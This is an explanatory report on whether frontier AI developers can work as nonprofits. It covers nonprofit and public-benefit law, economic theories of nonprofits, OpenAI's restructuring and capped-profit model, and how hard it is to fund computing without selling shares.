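# The nonprofit form for frontier AI developers: capital, talent, caution and accountability

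## What a nonprofit is and why an AI developer might choose to be one

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Almost every frontier developer is a company with shareholders or belongs to one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a partial exception. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit and has since taken in investors through a company, but a nonprofit still appoints that company's directors. A developer's legal form determines who gets the money if the technology is profitable, and who can overrule the people building it.

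### What the law means by a nonprofit

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it has no owners and may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it, such as directors and officers. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. It still allows salaries that are reasonable for the work. The surplus has to stay in the organization, where some of it may go toward free meals, longer holidays and better offices, as well as a better product (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001, *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*).

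A charitable nonprofit is also bound by the purpose stated in its founding document. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. As the nonprofit-law scholar Chan Loui explains, a charity that wants to use its existing assets for a different purpose must get a court's permission, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court can approve the change only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must stay reasonably close to the old. An ordinary company can switch businesses far more easily. OpenAI's purpose does not oblige it to build AGI itself, and it has said it would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others reach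 AGI safely.

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can vote them out, and a buyer with enough shares can take the company over. Nobody can buy a nonprofit, and although some nonprofits have voting members, many have a self-perpetuating board, whose directors choose new directors and their own successors. This structure is attractive because the board can ignore investors. But the board can also perform badly for a long time, because the main outsider with power over it is the attorney general, the state legal officer who supervises charities on the public's behalf.

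A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, falls between the two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the rule in Delaware, where many US companies incorporate: directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

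| | Ordinary company | PBC | Charitable nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shareholders | Shareholders | None |
| Who usually picks directors | Shareholders | Shareholders | The sitting directors |
| What directors must serve | Shareholders' financial interests | A balance of three interests | The charitable purpose |
| Where profits can go | To shareholders | To shareholders | Back into the purpose |

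"Balance" is a loose word, and the directors decide for themselves how to do it. Chan Loui notes that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on how, or whether, it serves the public good. The form therefore allows a board to serve the public but does little to require it. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, adds that Delaware wrote the statute for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a purpose, whereas OpenAI was a mission-driven body that used the PBC to legitimise profit. OpenAI's PBC departs from the default in one respect. Its directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions on safety and security, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes former employees.

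### Tax exemption, and two kinds of charity

A nonprofit is formed under state law and gets its federal tax exemption separately. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from income tax on money they earn pursuing their purpose, and it lets donors deduct their gifts. In exchange, the organisation must not pass its earnings to insiders, must stay out of election campaigns and must file a public yearly return, Form 990. An AI laboratory that spends more than it earns gains little from the income tax exemption. The deduction matters more because it makes large gifts cheaper for donors.

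The tax code divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. A public charity either draws its support from government or a broad range of donors, or is an institution such as a school, church or hospital. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and is subject to stricter rules. It must pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, and together with its insiders it may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

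The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's company, is a public charity despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the 5% payout rule therefore does not apply to it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. The filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and showed about $41 million in grants for that year. Five per cent of that stake would be more than $8 billion.

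An organisation that rich can pass as publicly supported because the test measures income over five years, not wealth. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $7.69 million in qualifying gifts since 2020 out of $8.87 million in total support. That is 86.75%, and the threshold is one third. The figure fell from 98.78% the year before, in a year when the nonprofit took in $4,433 in gifts and $686,838 in investment income. Dividends count towards total support and so lower the percentage, while gains from selling shares are excluded. The Foundation could therefore find the test harder to pass if it relied on large dividends than if it sold stock.

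That return covers a year before the restructuring of October 2025, and some commentators have since wondered whether the nonprofit has become a private foundation. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that it still qualifies as a public charity. If it were a private foundation, the payout rule would cost it money, but the limit on business holdings would threaten its purpose, which is to control a company of which it owns about a quarter. Foundations that control large businesses, such as the Danish one behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk, are more common in Europe, probably partly because of the American limit.

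### Why give up the profits?

Tax advantages do not explain why anyone chooses the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was founded in 1892, before the United States had a lasting income tax, and that most donors get no significant tax benefit from giving.

The usual explanation for why nonprofits exist goes back to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 Columbia Law Review article, still ranks his idea as the leading economic theory of the subject. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for situations where buyers or donors cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. A parent does not see what happens in the nursery all day, and someone who pays for famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive. A profit-seeking supplier could cut corners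 and keep the savings. A nonprofit's manager cannot keep them, so has less reason to cut corners, and people who understand this will prefer the nonprofit.

Glaeser and Shleifer turned the idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose nonprofit status. The founder first picks a status, then sells one unit of a good at price *P*, and only afterwards decides on its quality, *q*, which costs *c*(*q*) to provide and which no court can verify. For each unit of quality withheld, the founder suffers a non-monetary loss of *b*, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. A for-profit founder keeps the whole surplus, *P* − *c*(*q*), so raises quality until one more unit would cost *b*. A nonprofit founder can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites and values each dollar of them at δ, which is less than one. Money saved on quality is therefore worth less to the nonprofit founder,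 who raises quality until one more unit would cost *b*/δ. Buyers expect this higher quality and pay the nonprofit a higher price.

An invented example shows when a founder does better with a for-profit. Let quality *q* cost *q*²/2, with *b* at 1 and δ at one half. The for-profit founder then delivers quality 1 and the nonprofit founder quality 2. Suppose the promised quality is 3, and buyers reduce the price by 4 for each unit they expect to be missing. If the good as promised is worth 12, the nonprofit sells it for 8. Its founder gets 2, after valuing perquisites at half and subtracting the loss from skimping, while the for-profit founder gets 1.5. If the good is worth 20, the nonprofit founder gets 6 and the for-profit founder 9.5. The for-profit becomes the better choice once the good is worth more than 13, even though the founder's character hasn't changed. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude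 that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, which ought to worry anyone who plans to put frontier AI inside one.

The commitment also works only if the founder cannot collect the money and later convert to a for-profit company. In 2001 the two economists thought American law made the commitment "pretty credible", because conversions, mostly of hospitals, came with restrictions on how the profits could be used, though they conceded that abuses happened.

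There are other ways to assure buyers of quality. Glaeser and Shleifer note that diamond sellers are ordinary businesses because buyers can rely on a gemological institute, itself a nonprofit, to grade the stones. Similarly, nonprofit inspectors of AI might provide some of the assurance that a nonprofit developer is supposed to provide.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and faults the theory for comparing what a nonprofit manager gains by cheating with what a for-profit manager gains. The criticism has some merit, because people deciding whether to cheat weigh what they could gain against what they could lose, and a manager with less to gain may also have less to lose.

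### The theory against OpenAI's founding statement

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted to become a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. This closely matches Glaeser and Shleifer's account of a founder who gives up profit so that others will believe a promise about later conduct.

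There were no customers yet, so the promise had to persuade donors and researchers. Hansmann's argument fits the donors well, because they had pledged $1 billion and had no means of checking what a laboratory would do with human-level AI decades later. It fits the researchers too. The statement's opening passage ends with the hope that the goal and the structure would matter most "to the best in the field", and later evidence suggests that they did matter. Former employees told a court that nonprofit control had been critical to attracting and keeping talent. They were supporting a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, but OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the same filing with approval. The claim is probably true, since opponents in the lawsuit agree on it.

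The theory applies much less well to the general public, whom the mission names as the beneficiary. In the model, the founder has a reason to commit because buyers pay less when they expect poor quality. People who would suffer from a dangerous AI system do not pay the founder, so they cannot create that incentive.

A second weakness is that the nonprofit form reduces only financial motives. A researcher may want to reach AGI first for glory, or because they sincerely believe rivals would handle it worse, and a ban on dividends affects neither motive. Perquisites are also a problem. In a hospital they are nicer offices, but in an AI laboratory they include enormous computers and the freedom to pursue one's own research, which many scientists may value nearly as much as cash. If they do, δ is close to one, and at δ = 1 the nonprofit founder in the model behaves exactly like the for-profit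 founder.

The wording has since drifted. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement on the day it came out, with the aim that AI be as widely distributed "as is possible safely"; the version on OpenAI's website now has only "as possible". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 still described the mission as unconstrained by a need for financial return, and the return for 2024 dropped the phrase. Neither edit alters the legal purpose in the certificate of incorporation. They do suggest that the organisation no longer wished to describe itself in quite the old way, and its changes of structure point in the same direction:

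- **2015:** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit, with founders who expect donations to cover the cost.
- **2019:** The nonprofit sets up a capped-profit company, which it controls and in which investors' returns have a ceiling.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstates him within days.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI announces a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC that, as Chan Loui describes it, the nonprofit would no longer control.
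- **May 2025:** After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI says that the nonprofit will keep control after all.
- **October 2025:** A recapitalisation replaces the capped interests with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps a 26% stake and the power to appoint and replace every director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
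- **2026:** OpenAI files confidential papers in June for a possible sale of shares to the public, with no date fixed, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports.

Other AI developers have stayed nonprofit. The Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, publishes language models with their training data and code. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online to build open models, and later incorporated as a nonprofit research institute. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, works on AI systems that are safe by design. All three are far smaller than OpenAI.

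Anyone choosing a form for a frontier developer, or judging an existing one, needs to answer four questions. Can the developer raise enough money without selling shares? Can it hire and keep researchers when its rivals pay in shares? Will its board hold back a model when waiting is expensive? And who can enforce the organisation's purpose if the board neglects it?

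## Raising money without selling shares

OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, a shortfall roughly 80% larger than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that the company also expects about $35 billion of revenue, so its total spending is probably near $80 billion. A company covers a gap like that mainly by selling shares. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it must rely on gifts, grants, sales and loans.

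### What a frontier developer spends

Most of the money goes on computing, to train models and to run them for users (inference). Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts computing in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, an annual rate of more than $22 billion.

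By the third quarter, Anthropic's operating costs had reached $17.5 billion, and it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's plans are of similar size. It gave investors a figure of $600 billion for computing in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

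Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the explanation in Anthropic's filing that computing rented at short notice costs "significantly more" than computing under contracts of several years. But Tully estimates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its main long contracts by value. A nonprofit laboratory that depends on one grant after another could hardly sign such contracts, so it might have to pay the higher short-term price for all its computing.

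Staff cost less than computing, but they are still a large expense. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's staff cost about $1 billion from August to December 2025, compared with $4 billion for inference. By Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic had roughly $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which leaves about $2.9 billion for everything else, including pay.

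Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), but that has to support every church, university and food bank in the country. Foundations supplied 19% of it, or about $117 billion, according to The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA* (2026). Corporations gave $44 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls a record share of giving. OpenAI's cash burn this year is slightly more than that corporate total.

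Individual foundations spend much less than OpenAI. The Gates Foundation's 2026 budget of $9 billion, including running costs, would cover about ten weeks of OpenAI's cash burn. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, another of the world's largest, awarded about $1.5 billion in 2024.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the nonprofit, because much of a developer's spending serves customers, and a laboratory with few customers could avoid it. Research and development spending is a better measure of what it takes to build the models. OpenAI's rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The 2025 figure is still twice the Gates Foundation's budget.

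### Gifts

OpenAI's first donors pledged $1 billion, a figure Elon Musk suggested. His co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger figure to avoid sounding hopeless, and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's later count, the nonprofit received about $137 million in cash, roughly a seventh of the pledge, and less than a third of that cash came from Musk. It also received cloud computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Google and Microsoft.

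Donations were enough to run a good research laboratory. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, and in June 2018, while still funded by donations, it published the first of its GPT language models. But DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, spent more than $400 million in 2017, and OpenAI's founders had already decided that they could not keep up by relying on donations.

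Their emails, which OpenAI published during its legal fight with Musk, show how early they reached that view. In July 2017 Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of that year, become a for-profit for research and hardware in 2018, and perhaps turn into a government project later. In an update on fundraising at the end of January 2018, he wrote that people who took AGI seriously had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk thought the best hope was to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and use its profits. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

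OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and they support its argument that it needed investors. But Musk, its opponent in court, wrote the bluntest of them. It's harder to know how much a determined campaign for donations could have raised, because the founders had moved on to other plans within two years.

Brockman's observation about appetite is probably the most useful point in the correspondence. A donor who gives $100 million gets nothing back, whereas an investor who puts in the same sum may get back ten times as much. There are also far more potential investors. Pension funds and insurers manage trillions of dollars for other people, which they may use to buy shares but may not give away. Even a fund manager who agrees completely with a laboratory's mission can support it with that money only by investing.

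Gifts can also stop. Musk withheld money from OpenAI in 2017 while the founders argued over who would control a future company, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. Relying on one donor can also create a tax problem. The usual test for a public charity counts a single private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A laboratory that depended on one billionaire could fail the test and become a private foundation.

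### Grants, donated computing and new philanthropy

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, has been funded by one family fortune and some outside help. Paul Allen paid for it until he died in 2018, and his estate continued to support it. In August 2025 Ai2 announced $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. The National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, promised $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia promised $77 million in hardware and software.

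This award is large by academic standards, at about $30 million a year. The agency could not easily give a hundred times as much, because its whole budget, which covers all the sciences, is about $9 billion a year. A five-year grant also commits a laboratory to a plan at the start, which is awkward in a field where the best methods can change within months.

In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The money is for turning NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. The project sounds worthwhile, but Ai2 can't spend the gift on a better language model.

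Companies that sell computing power have commercial reasons to donate it. Researchers who learn on a company's chips or cloud may become customers, and spare capacity costs the owner less than its list price. The cloud company CoreWeave lent EleutherAI the chips to train GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model released in 2022. Donated computing can work very well for a single model, but it is a poor basis for a laboratory that intends to compete with its donors, because they can decline to renew the gift.

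Philanthropists who worry about AI have supported newer nonprofits. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Yoshua Bengio expected the money to fund roughly 18 months of research. LawZero plans to develop an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and that could check the behaviour of companies' AI systems. The sum is reasonable for that plan, but it would not be enough to compete with those companies.

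Anthropic spent about $2.6 million an hour on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, each source of money would last as follows:

| Money | Amount | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Cash gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit | $137 million | A little over two days |
| National Science Foundation and Nvidia to Ai2, over five years | $152 million | About two and a half days |
| LawZero's starting funds | $30 million | About 12 hours |
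| Google to Ai2 in 2026, with credits | $6.8 million | Under three hours |
| The Gates Foundation's entire 2026 budget | $9 billion | Nearly five months |

Much larger gifts may be coming from people who got rich on AI. Anthropic matches some of its employees' donations, and Nolan reports that the programme added $2 billion in non-cash charges to the company's costs in the third quarter. Donors like these could pay for a serious nonprofit laboratory. But their fortunes consist of shares in for-profit developers, so the gifts would shrink whenever those shares lost value, and the donors would own shares in the laboratory's competitors.

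### Customers and lenders

Nonprofits can become very large by selling things. Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group with nonprofit parent organizations, had operating revenue of about $116 billion in 2024, more than three times the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. But Kaiser's surplus from operations was only $569 million, about half a cent for each dollar of revenue, and the group has been treating the public since 1945.

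Large nonprofits also borrow. Harvard University sold $750 million of bonds in April 2025, when it already had an endowment of more than $50 billion. Its lenders could look to tuition fees, research contracts and investments for repayment, rather than to future discoveries. Kaiser Permanente's lenders can look to premiums from more than 12 million members.

A young AI laboratory has nothing like this to show. However well the borrower does, a lender gets back at most the loan plus interest. Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of succeeding and repaying a one-year loan, and a 70% chance of repaying nothing. The lender would have to charge 233% interest to break even on average. A buyer of shares might accept the same odds, because a success could make the shares worth fifty times what the buyer paid.

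The laboratory's collateral gives lenders little security either, because its chips lose value within a few years and a rival may overtake its best model within months. Lenders to an ordinary company are also partly protected by its shareholders, who lose their money first if the company does badly. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so only past surpluses and gifts can absorb losses before lenders do.

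Dina notes that even OpenAI finds borrowing expensive, because the main credit agencies have not rated it. A charity, however, can often borrow through a public authority at a lower interest rate, because the lenders owe no federal income tax on the interest. This suits hospital buildings better than AI, because tax law limits the average term of such a loan to 120% of the useful life of whatever it pays for. A laboratory would have to repay a loan for chips that last five years in about six years.

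Sales could eventually replace loans. Anthropic produced about $3.45 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, by Tully's calculation, so a nonprofit with the same customers could have paid for some growth itself. But it would first have needed a way to cover its early losses without investors. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, and investors covered the difference. Even when Anthropic was producing surplus cash, its revenue was far too small for what it wanted to build. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 and more than $100 billion when it listed its shares that November.

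### Evidence from hospitals

American hospitals allow a fairer comparison of the two forms, because nonprofits and for-profits provide the same service in the same cities. In *Ownership Form and Trapped Capital in the Hospital Industry*, Hansmann, Kessler and McClellan (2003) studied how quickly each form cuts capacity when demand falls. Between 1980 and 1999, the total days patients spent in US short-stay hospitals fell by 45%, but the number of beds fell by only 25%. They suspected that nonprofit ownership explained much of the gap, since no shareholder or buyer could force a nonprofit hospital to shrink.

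The study covered city and suburban zip codes from 1985 to 1994. Each hospital's beds counted towards the zip codes around it, with more weight for the nearer ones. It measured demand by the change in the number of elderly people on Medicare, the public insurance programme. It then estimated how much the number of beds under each type of owner rose or fell with demand, comparing zip codes within the same metropolitan area so that differences between cities such as Boston and Houston would not distort the answer.

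Hansmann and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals responded most to a fall in demand. Public hospitals and religious nonprofits came next, and secular nonprofits were clearly the slowest. The religious hospitals fit the explanation rather well, because a church is not legally an owner but often has real influence over its hospitals and other uses for the money.

The study is about shrinking, but an AI laboratory's problem is how to grow. Hansmann and colleagues cite two older studies, from 1970 and 1987, which found that for-profits had a larger market share in places where the population had recently grown fast. Both studies attribute this largely to nonprofits' difficulty in raising capital quickly. *Does the Profit Motive Make Jack Nimble?* (Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues, 2006) also starts from a model in which the two forms have different aims and costs of capital. The model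 predicts that for-profit hospitals will enter and leave markets faster than nonprofit ones.

The evidence is weaker for growth than for decline, because fast-growing places may attract for-profits for other reasons, such as having fewer old charitable hospitals to compete with. Nonprofits also caught up eventually, as the for-profit share before 1966 rose when demand grew quickly and fell back when growth slowed, partly because some for-profit hospitals became nonprofits. A patient community can wait a few years for a nonprofit hospital, but an AI laboratory that needed several years to respond to demand could miss most of the growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year.

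A nonprofit AI developer that managed to build huge data centres might also be slow to shut them down once they stopped serving its mission, because nobody outside the board could ask for the money back.

### How far a surplus goes

A hypothetical nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion of annual revenue and a 20% surplus, which is high by Kaiser's standards, has $200 million a year for growth. If a rival of the same size sells $10 billion of new shares, the nonprofit would need 50 years to accumulate the same amount, assuming its revenue stays the same.

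The nonprofit can do better by investing its surplus. If each dollar it invests adds a dollar to yearly revenue, revenue and surplus both grow by 20% a year, and the total reaches $10 billion after about 13 years. If each dollar adds three dollars of revenue, growth is 60% a year and reaching that total takes a little over seven years. Loans would shorten the time further. If a bank lent it three times the yearly surplus, that would add $600 million, for a first-year total of $800 million, though interest would reduce later surpluses.

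So a nonprofit with an excellent product can grow quickly by normal standards and still be far behind. The rival invests its $10 billion in the first year and has the better model by the second. Customers may then leave the nonprofit, which would reduce the surplus it was counting on.

### Can a nonprofit wait for costs to fall?

The best counterargument is that AI gets cheaper very fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $10 billion to reach today will cost about $770 million in a year and $59 million in two. After about 18 months, the hypothetical nonprofit could pay for it out of one year's surplus. A laboratory willing to be 18 months behind might therefore not need shareholders.

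However, Epoch AI illustrates the trend with the price of using finished models, and the price of training new ones may not fall as fast. Its earlier research suggested that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the nonprofit would wait about three and a half years.

In November 2025 the nonprofit Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Computing for the largest model would have cost about $2.75 million at ordinary rental prices. That model scored about 58% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, which was about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 17 months earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month as Olmo 3, scored about 92%. Olmo 3 did better in mathematics. It scored 77% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, close to what OpenAI's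 o1 model had scored about a year before.

Laboratories run these tests slightly differently, so the match is rough, but a lag of 12 to 17 months is impressive for a few million dollars of computing. It's much closer to the optimistic calculation than to the pessimistic one.

There are reasons not to rely on it. Exam scores probably overstate the ability of small models, which tend to fall further behind on long practical jobs such as writing software. And Ai2 had help from richer developers, because it trained Olmo 3 partly on worked reasoning from open models made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If companies like these stopped releasing their models, a nonprofit would find it harder to follow them. Falling costs also help the leaders, who have so far used the savings to build more powerful models. OpenAI's research spending more than doubled in 2025 even as each level of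 ability became cheaper.

Whether the lag matters depends on what the nonprofit is for. Scientists who want to trace a model's behaviour to its training data can learn a lot from Olmo 3, but they can't do that work on a more capable model whose maker keeps the data secret. LawZero may not need the largest model either. But a laboratory that wants to decide when the most dangerous systems come out has to be among the first to build them, because it can't delay systems that its rivals have already released. OpenAI's founders wanted to be first, and their capped-profit company took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

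## Bringing in investors while the nonprofit keeps control

A nonprofit can bring in investors through a company that it controls. OpenAI's nonprofit set up such a company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019 and moved most of its staff there. OpenAI (2019) wrote that no existing legal structure balanced raising capital against serving the mission, so it made OpenAI LP a capped-profit company.

### How the capped-profit company paid people

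OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form in which one partner manages the business and the others only provide money. The nonprofit controlled the managing partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Their contracts opened with prominent warnings, and they had to accept that the mission came first, even if that cost them their whole stake, and that the company might never make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors anything.

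The money was to move in this order:

1. The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the company and received a capped stake of its own, at a value based on an independent appraisal.
2. Each investor agreed a cap with OpenAI before putting money in. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment.
3. If the company made a profit, the board decided whether to pay it out or spend it on research.
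4. Everyone with a capped stake took a share of whatever the company paid out, until they reached their caps.
5. Once an investor reached the cap, the nonprofit received everything that the investor's stake would otherwise have earned.

If an investor put $10 million into the first round, the cap is $1 billion. The investor gets whatever the stake earns up to that amount, and the nonprofit gets anything above it.

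| Earnings of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

TechCrunch used the same $10 million example when OpenAI announced the plan, and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. Even if an investor made ten times the original stake, the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake. Most of what the nonprofit held therefore resembled a call option, a contract that pays only if a price rises above a set level. It would be worth a great deal if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and very little otherwise.

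OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The deal with investors largely excluded AGI itself. The nonprofit reserved the right to govern AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's licensing plans would have given investors none of its financial benefits.

### How later rounds pushed the nonprofit back in the queue

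Each new investor had its own cap, and the nonprofit would begin to receive large returns only after the company had paid all the investors up to their caps. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors could receive up to about $10 billion. Microsoft was not in that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps.

By 2023, investors were due a much larger sum ahead of the nonprofit. *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) describes a new investment that brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered the $13 billion, and then 49% until it received another $92 billion. After that, its shares would pass to the nonprofit.

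At those rates, OpenAI would have to pay out about $17 billion in the first stage and $188 billion in the second, or $205 billion in total, before Microsoft's share ended. The nonprofit's stake in 2023 was reportedly about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain, so it would collect less than $4 billion from the second stage. Even assuming that OpenAI earned $350 million in 2024 and then doubled its profit every year, Kahn expected Microsoft to wait about a decade. But OpenAI is still losing tens of billions of dollars a year.

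Microsoft's limit of $105 billion was about eight times its investment. That fits a 2021 remark by Altman, quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites 2023 reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the reports were right, a cap of $1 billion would become about $2.5 billion after five years and $38 billion after twenty. Investors' earnings would have had to grow very fast for a very long time before the nonprofit received any of the excess.

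The cap also covered only one of the ways Microsoft could make money from OpenAI. The news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, most of them exhibits his side had chosen, and found a July 2019 email from Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood. She wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She thought the real money would come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025), more than twice the most Microsoft could have received under its cap. That is revenue rather than profit, but anyone who designs a cap should check what else the investor sells to the company.

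The 2019 agreement also limited the nonprofit's control. Major decisions, such as a change of structure or a merger, needed approval from investors who had supplied a majority of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it could block any of these decisions even though it had no seat on the board.

It also had informal influence. OpenAI said in March 2019 that it could create the most value by concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. By 2020 it was building its first product, because it had to show investors some revenue. Mira Murati, then a senior executive, testified that a $100 million revenue target was the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022, and that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep getting money from Microsoft. The board kept its legal authority throughout, but a laboratory that needs another few billion dollars every two years will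 pay close attention to potential funders.

### What investors asked for in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By December 2024 it had raised more than that and was still far from AGI. OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the amount of capital it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

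Two funding rounds show how hard investors pushed OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. News reports at the time said investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank promised $10 billion at first and up to $30 billion more if, by the end of 2025 or in some cases early 2026, OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the order in which profits reach the people with a claim on them.

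OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because of its structure. The company had an obvious interest in saying so while it sought approval to change that structure, but SoftBank's written condition supports the claim.

The objection makes sense for a late investor. Someone who bought in 2019 had little reason to object to a cap of 100 times their investment, but someone who buys when the company is worth $300 billion, with a cap of, say, five times, reaches that cap when it is worth about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is already asking new investors for a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Capped stakes are also awkward to trade. Each one had its own terms, and its value depended partly on caps that other people had negotiated in private, which would be nearly impossible to explain to buyers on a stock exchange.

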